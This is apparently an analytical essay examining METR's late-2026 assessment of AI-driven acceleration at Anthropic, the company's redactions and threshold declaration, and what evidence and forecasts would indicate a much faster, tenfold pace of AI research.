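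The AECI also favours well-specified, checkable tasks. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### The unreleased models

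METR's analysis included three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that training ended in July for the one code-named Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4.

Internal models matter because the period after October 2025 is short. Suppose Anthropic had released five models at two-month intervals from October 2025 to June 2026, and each score had a typical error of 3 points. The slope of a line fitted to the scores would have a standard error of 5.7 points a year. Adding three internal models from July, September and October 2026 would reduce it to 3.2 points a year.

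Mowshowitz thinks that adding the internal models to the chart defeats an argument one could make from the public models alone, that Mythos Preview was a single step up and progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. Anthropic's published estimates rose as more data arrived, from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. Infobae explains that METR then got 1.9 because it included newer internal models.

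However, the points at the end of a line have the most influence on its slope, and outsiders can't test those points. An evaluator also has to date old and new models the same way. Suppose capability rises by a steady 1 point a month and every model is released two months after its training ends. If the evaluator dates the older models by their release and the newest by the end of its training, the newest will appear 2 points above the trend. A year's rise will look like 14 points instead of 12, a false acceleration of 17%.

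The tests behind each score can also change. According to abstatisticalconsulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR had not expected a large acceleration. It reasoned that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out and that progress depends heavily on training compute, so some other input would have to grow a great deal to double the pace.

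Besides AI, the obvious explanation for the acceleration in capabilities was more compute. METR had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute and says it is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders can't check those figures, but Kaplan later gave figures for training runs that were smaller than outsiders had assumed. This makes it less likely that compute explains the whole trend, although it doesn't rule out exceptions such as Mythos Preview.

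Even with training compute ruled out, the speed-up could have causes other than AI. Anthropic could have hired more researchers, given them more chips for experiments, or adopted better training methods that people had developed earlier. In August, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, but believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR similarly thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

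Even if both of METR's central figures are right, AI alone has not doubled the pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, so AI multiplied it by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times its old level for AI alone to have doubled it.

AI's contribution could be somewhat larger. If AI had already raised the pace by 10% during the baseline period, the speedup compared with no AI would be nearly 1.8x.

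The staff's own estimates were much higher. In October they reported a twelvefold productivity gain, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The Indian Express presents that figure as an average, but Infobae presents it as the upper end of the answers. METR considered it very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into answering informal Slack polls and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

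Even if researchers really were 12 times as productive, the effect on overall AI progress would depend on the labour exponent in Greenblatt's formula. Progress would be 2.9 times as fast with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, but only 1.6 times as fast with the exponent of 0.25 implied by Anthropic's April estimate. If the staff overstated their gain by a factor of two, the results drop to 2.1 and 1.4. The surveys and interviews are consistent with AI doubling the pace, as METR says, but also with much smaller effects.

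The interviews were more useful for learning how AI contributes. Employees told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

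Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions and the AECI trend, but not the growth of training compute, most of the reasoning behind the 80%, or the forecasts for future models. Mowshowitz infers that METR was free to present only part of its case, and that the full case is stronger. That may be true, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

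Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that describing exactly what is driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and might help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

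This is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one to withhold ratios. Anthropic could publish how fast its training compute, research staff and experiments grew after October 2025 compared with before, without revealing how many chips it has or what it does with them. Readers could then judge whether those inputs explain the acceleration. A second evaluator with the same access could repeat the analysis, which would at least show how much the conclusion depends on METR's judgment. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and wants legislators to see the full report.

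The dispute goes beyond this one report. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

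These arrangements affect the evidence on acceleration more than they affect most safety findings. An evaluator can say that a model helped with a dangerous task without explaining how the developer trained it, but it is much harder to explain why research has become faster without discussing the research.

### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

While METR was finishing its assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus had to warn investors about serious risks, so successive versions show how the company's position changed.

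In the first version, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* notes that the warning concerned future models. Anthropic also told investors that it did not currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

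On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the next day's version of the prospectus, it said that the company had met the threshold.

The two statements are compatible, because the declaration rested on expectations for future models. But Anthropic did not specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen some of the company's forecasts, but these were redacted. Outsiders can therefore criticise the measurement behind METR's 1.9, but they have almost nothing with which to assess Anthropic's expectations.

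A prospectus is also an unusual place to announce the result of a safety assessment. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to disclose, which gives the company a reason to declare early that a threshold has been met. News of fast progress may attract investors too. These incentives don't show that the declaration was wrong, but they make the missing forecasts more important.

However, there is a good argument for acting on expectations. Benchmark scores are available only after a company has done the research and trained the model. By the time anyone can prove from the scores that the pace has doubled, the company may already be using the resulting models to build the next ones.

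The declaration also has practical consequences. Zinner describes Anthropic's plans for this stage, which include recording all critical AI development, using AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and systematically testing whether models are aligned. The company separates these plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

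### Applying the rule's conditions

Anthropic's policy gives two ways to cross the threshold. The first requires models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and nobody involved claims that Anthropic has such models. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that, and METR found that AI still mostly assists people.

The second route is dramatic acceleration, and here the conditions give different answers:

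| Condition | Evidence by autumn 2026 | Met by observed progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the pace expected without significant AI help | AI multiplied the pace by about 1.6, on METR's central figures | Probably not, on a strict reading |
| Twice the fastest sustained pace without such help | 1.9 times the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | Uncertain, but more likely not |
| Automation plausibly explains a substantial part | Perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Yes |
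| Even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues | METR saw no major bottleneck in the next 12 months | Probably |

The first condition is the hardest to interpret. Read strictly, it compares today's pace with the pace the company would achieve now without AI, and a factor of 1.6 falls short. But this reading makes the third condition almost redundant, because if AI had doubled the pace by that measure, it would explain a substantial part of the doubling. This suggests a looser reading, in which the expected pace is projected from the trend before AI mattered, and the third condition is needed because other causes could have contributed to the speedup. On that reading, METR's estimate of "around twice" comes close to satisfying the first condition.

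This may explain why informed people disagree. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not present herself as part of the investigating team, read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Readers would agree with her if they count METR's central judgment as the doubling and its 80% as the substantial part, but not if they require AI alone to account for a factor of 2.

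The second condition makes the test harder to meet on any reading, because METR's baseline is an average rather than Anthropic's fastest sustained pace. If the fastest pace was 10% above the average, the factor of 1.9 becomes 1.7. The comparison with other developers is also evidence against a doubling, since 1.4 is well short of 2. But the policy doesn't specify whether catching up with competitors counts as progress.

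On the last condition, METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, data or compute would stop further progress within a year. But it said it was not confident in this conclusion, and that its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. It described a "significant risk" of faster acceleration, a weaker claim than "likely", the word used in the July policy.

Based on the evidence as a whole, Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks is about as likely as not to have doubled compared with its recent past. It is less likely that AI alone doubled it.

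Anthropic's expectation of a doubling is easier to defend. Suppose AI multiplied the pace by 1.6 in October and researcher uplift then doubled again, as the staff's answers suggest it had in the preceding few months. AI's contribution under Greenblatt's formula would rise to about 2.2 with a labour exponent of 0.55, or about 1.9 with an exponent of one third. Another doubling of uplift could therefore satisfy even the strict reading of the first condition, although the forecast relies on self-reports that METR does not trust.

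Most forecasters had expected less than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised, argues that those who were should take the result as evidence that their estimates were too low. That is reasonable, but their reasons for expecting less, such as dependence on compute, still count against the upper end of METR's range.

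### Anthropic's promised account

On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its scaling policy. The Mythos 5.2 system card contains a similar promise. A week later, Zinner found no separate announcement of the company's determination in its newsroom or on its policy page. Kaplan's December essay on log-perplexity is not the promised analysis.

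A useful account would state which past period Anthropic treats as its fastest without significant AI help, and what pace it would expect today without AI. It would also give the forecast behind the declaration of 10 November, with a date and a range, so that outsiders could later compare it with what happened. For example, if Anthropic expected its AECI score to rise by a certain number of points by mid-2027, publishing that number would reveal little about its methods.

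## What evidence would show a tenfold acceleration

METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to judge whether the pace of progress had roughly doubled. At ten times the old pace, the company would have made more than two years of progress in that time. An acceleration that large would be easier to notice than a doubling but much harder to measure. It would also rule out several explanations that are plausible for a doubling.

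### Ten years of progress in one

At a tenfold pace, a year's progress takes about five weeks. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double the pace and about 3.5 billion-fold (9¹⁰) at ten times the pace.

| How long the tenfold pace lasts | Progress at the old pace | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1 year | 9× |
| 10 weeks | 2 years | 81× |
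| 6 months | 5 years | 59,000× |
| 1 year | 10 years | 3.5 billion× |

A year at this pace is hard to believe. The hypothetical laboratory normally gained one tripling a year from more compute and one from better algorithms. A tenfold pace would require 20 triplings in a year. If compute still tripled only once, algorithms would have to supply the other 19, a more than billionfold improvement. Taken literally, this means that a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained a year later in a few minutes on a single H100 chip. Some methods help less in small training runs, so the real saving would be smaller, but it seems unlikely that current methods waste anywhere near that much.

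A short burst is far more plausible, since five weeks at a tenfold pace requires only about as much progress as a normal year. Just under six weeks at that pace, with the rest of the year at the normal pace, would fit two years of progress into one. Anyone who announces a tenfold acceleration should therefore say how long it lasted.

How long an acceleration lasts also helps to identify its cause. Suppose a company has saved up two years' worth of unused discoveries, as OpenAI may have done before its base models improved sharply in 2026. By using them while continuing new research at the normal pace, it could keep up a doubled pace for two years but a tenfold pace for less than twelve weeks.

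Buying more chips wouldn't easily explain a tenfold acceleration either. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher at Google DeepMind who guessed that work on its Gemini models might go five times as fast with ten times the compute. If that relationship held, going ten times as fast would take about 27 times the compute. To supply the missing speed, AI would have to provide a researcher uplift of about 50 to several thousand, depending on how much research relies on labour. But if a tenfold pace lasted six months, AI would be the leading explanation even before anyone saw the company's internal records.

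### Tests that wear out in weeks

Random errors in test scores matter less when the acceleration is tenfold. Suppose a capability index normally rises by 10 points a year, each score has a typical error of 3 points, and a company finishes three models a month apart. The slope through their scores has a standard error of about 25 points a year, which is too imprecise to detect a doubling to 20 points a year but good enough to detect an increase to 100. The 95% interval around 100 would run from about 50 to 150, so an evaluator could be confident of a large acceleration without knowing whether the factor was 5 or 15.

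This works only while better models still score higher on the tests. If scores on a benchmark normally take two years to climb from 10% to 90%, a tenfold acceleration would cut that to about ten weeks, which is hardly enough time for experts to write and check a replacement.

Time horizons would soon become impossible to measure. They originally doubled every seven months, so at ten times that pace they would double every three weeks. After a year, a horizon of 27 hours would have grown to about 2,000 years of full-time work, and no one can time a person on a task that long. Gains in log-perplexity would also become hard to detect, because it has a floor. If a normal year removes a third of the error above that floor, ten years' worth of progress would remove 98% of it.

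Measurements that rely on people would also be too slow. The field would make two and a half years' worth of progress between quarterly staff surveys. A trial comparing new AI tools with last year's could be out of date before the participants finished their projects. Evaluators could still use measurements that computers make quickly, such as how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score, or how often a new model beats its predecessor in direct competition. They would also need to prepare many much harder tasks in advance.

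### Signs visible to outsiders

Toner and colleagues warn that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy information that companies choose to release. But a tenfold acceleration would be harder to hide than a doubling, unless a company released none of its new models.

One sign would be several generations of models within a few months. At that pace, the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's example of a generation, would take two weeks instead of 20. The size of the steps matters, not the number of releases. If each large training run takes three months and a company does them one after another, it can complete only four in a year, so each new model would have to represent a 243-fold gain in effective compute to sustain a tenfold pace.

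Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs and experiments, so this delay need not stop progress from accelerating. That is possible, but a run that takes a third of the time on the same chips also uses only a third of the compute, so the company gives up some of the improvement that a full-length run would have produced.

Outsiders could also compare a company's results with the growth of its staff and data centres. If its models made several years of progress in a few months while both grew at their usual rate, something else must have caused the speedup. The company might, for example, have moved chips it already owned to research. Inference Magazine guesses, very roughly, that AI companies use 60% of their compute to serve customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. On those figures, a company that stopped serving customers could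 run seven times as many experiments without building more data centres. By the DeepMind researcher's estimate, this would make research about four times as fast, but customers would notice the loss of service.

If AI became much better at research in general, unrelated fields should speed up together. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records up to August. Discoveries of security flaws had risen most. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 catalogued flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026, about eleven times the 2025 rate. The rate rose about eightfold for the data-transfer tool cURL and a little under threefold for the Firefox browser.

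So by a simple count, one project had already passed a tenfold acceleration. But people had also spent much more money looking for flaws, and many of the new ones were minor. METR quotes figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that the number of published flaws rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw becomes public, so the second increase may eventually match the first.

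Before OpenAI's large release of results in October, METR found a smaller and less certain acceleration in mathematics. It found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic progress. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year from better software, while a tenfold pace would be about 500. This puzzled METR, because AI had done well on similar optimisation problems. It suggested, among other explanations, that AI companies may be finding better algorithms and not disclosing them. In August 2026, the fields that METR could observe were not speeding up together.

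### Delays outside software

A tenfold acceleration means that a project that normally takes ten years finishes in one. By Amdahl's law, the steps that AI can't shorten must then take less than a tenth of the original time.

In biomedical research, steps that AI can't easily speed up usually take much of a project's time. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some diseases researchers must then wait for the animals to age. Ethics committees, contracts between universities and peer review add more delays. In Blekhman's example, reading the literature and forming hypotheses take only 5% of a project's time, so AI could save little by speeding them up.

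A new drug has to go through three phases of trials in people. The first usually takes several months, the second up to two years and the third one to four years. A regulator then spends most of another year on its review. Hardware has similar delays, since a chip factory takes several years to build and a large power station can take longer. Inference Magazine expects the number of experiments people can run to be the main limit in medicine, chip research and robotics.

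Many of these delays come from how people organise research, which they can change. Blekhman describes a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from a drug designed with AI to experimental data in 24 hours. To make this possible, it built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that the speed came from the rebuilt laboratory rather than from AI. That seems right, but the example also shows that some of the delays on Blekhman's list are avoidable, and faster AI gives companies a stronger reason to avoid them.

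Doing steps in parallel can save years even in human trials. In 2020, companies took Covid-19 vaccines from the virus's published genome to authorisation in about eleven months, whereas earlier vaccines had often taken ten years. They overlapped trial phases and began manufacturing before they had the results. But they also had years of earlier research and enormous public funding, and the virus was spreading so quickly that trials soon had enough infections to compare. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia would still have to wait for participants to develop the condition.

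Better prediction would yield more drugs from the same number of trials. If 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, a perfect method of choosing them would yield ten times as many, and any real method would yield fewer than that. Simulation could replace some experiments, but AlphaFold's predictions have not so far reduced the number of protein structures that laboratories solve by experiment.

A reader of Blekhman's essay suggests checking whether AI chooses treatments well by testing a few that it ranks low alongside those it ranks high. If the high-ranked treatments don't succeed more often, the ranking has saved no experiments.

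Running ten times as many projects at once would take about ten times as many patients, which a rare disease may not have. The extra drugs would still arrive after the usual delay, so seeing few new drugs in 2028 would be weak evidence against an acceleration that began in 2027. Completed trials and devices that outsiders can test are slow to arrive, but they are much harder to inflate than counts of papers.

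### What forecasters expect

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of a threefold acceleration, defined as six years of growth in effective compute (the growth from 2018 to 2024) happening within a two-year period before 2029. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a median answer of 20% among eight AI experts and 8% among ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Progress at ten times the normal pace for a little over five months, and at the normal pace for the rest of the two years, would also count as a threefold acceleration. Anyone who gave the threefold acceleration an 8% chance should therefore give a tenfold burst of that length at most 8%.

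AI Impacts asked researchers how likely the argument for a more than tenfold acceleration was to be broadly correct. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer in 2023 was "41-60%", the same as in 2016 and 2022. The median estimate of the chance that technological progress would become explosive was 20% within two years of AI that outperforms people at every task, and 80% within 30 years. Only 15% of the people contacted took the survey. Both questions are about what happens once AI can do nearly everything, so the answers don't help much in judging when an acceleration might come.

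Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how well the best model would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the score was imprecise because it represented five problems out of 15. Forecasts about the pace of research may also be more accurate than this one, but the error is a reason not to treat the low figures from 2025 as an upper limit.

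The results of 2026 led several forecasters to expect automated research much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) came out five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic and cites that assessment as its most important evidence. It forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* gives the same event somewhat lower odds. Greenblatt had already raised an estimate from about 15% earlier in the year, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, after AI began completing very large software projects whose results are easy to check.

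| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | "Likely" |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Under 50%, but not far under |
| Redwood Research (Greenblatt) | Full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | Just under 30% |

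None of these events is the same as a tenfold pace. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating. METR's findings moved Davidson strongly towards expecting early automation but only moderately towards expecting continued acceleration, which depends on whether each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to produce the next one.

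The new forecasts also rest on little data. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a factor that high had been less than 4%. They then kept only the model's scenarios that matched the new figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But a model with such a surprising error may have the wrong structure, and selecting scenarios can't fix that. They looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

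The choice of how to extrapolate can change such dates by more than a year. In one version of their analysis, Lifland and colleagues assume that the factor was 1.2 in May 2026. If it keeps growing by the same proportion every six months as it did from 1.2 to 1.7, it will reach 10 in the middle of 2029. If instead the part above 1 keeps growing by the same proportion as it did from 0.2 to 0.7, the factor will reach 10 around November 2027. Two data points aren't enough to determine which curve is right.

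Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes even more alarming predictions. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking personally, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier, and reports that most people worried about such risks expect them in a few years. Many of these forecasters belong to the same small community and reacted to the same METR assessment, much of which Anthropic had redacted, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently. Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, also says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

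The 2025 pilot asked forecasters how hypothetical results would change their answers. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose from 8% to 18%, while the expert forecasters' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, because many already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

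Even when asked to assume a tenfold acceleration, the two groups still disagreed about its consequences, such as whether world energy use would either double or halve within a year. The medians could easily change because there were so few participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

AI may soon be able to complete the month-long projects that mattered to the superforecasters. A working month is about 170 hours, and METR measured time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a month around September 2027. Models would then succeed half the time on month-long tasks with checkable answers. Doing better than people on open-ended research will probably take longer.
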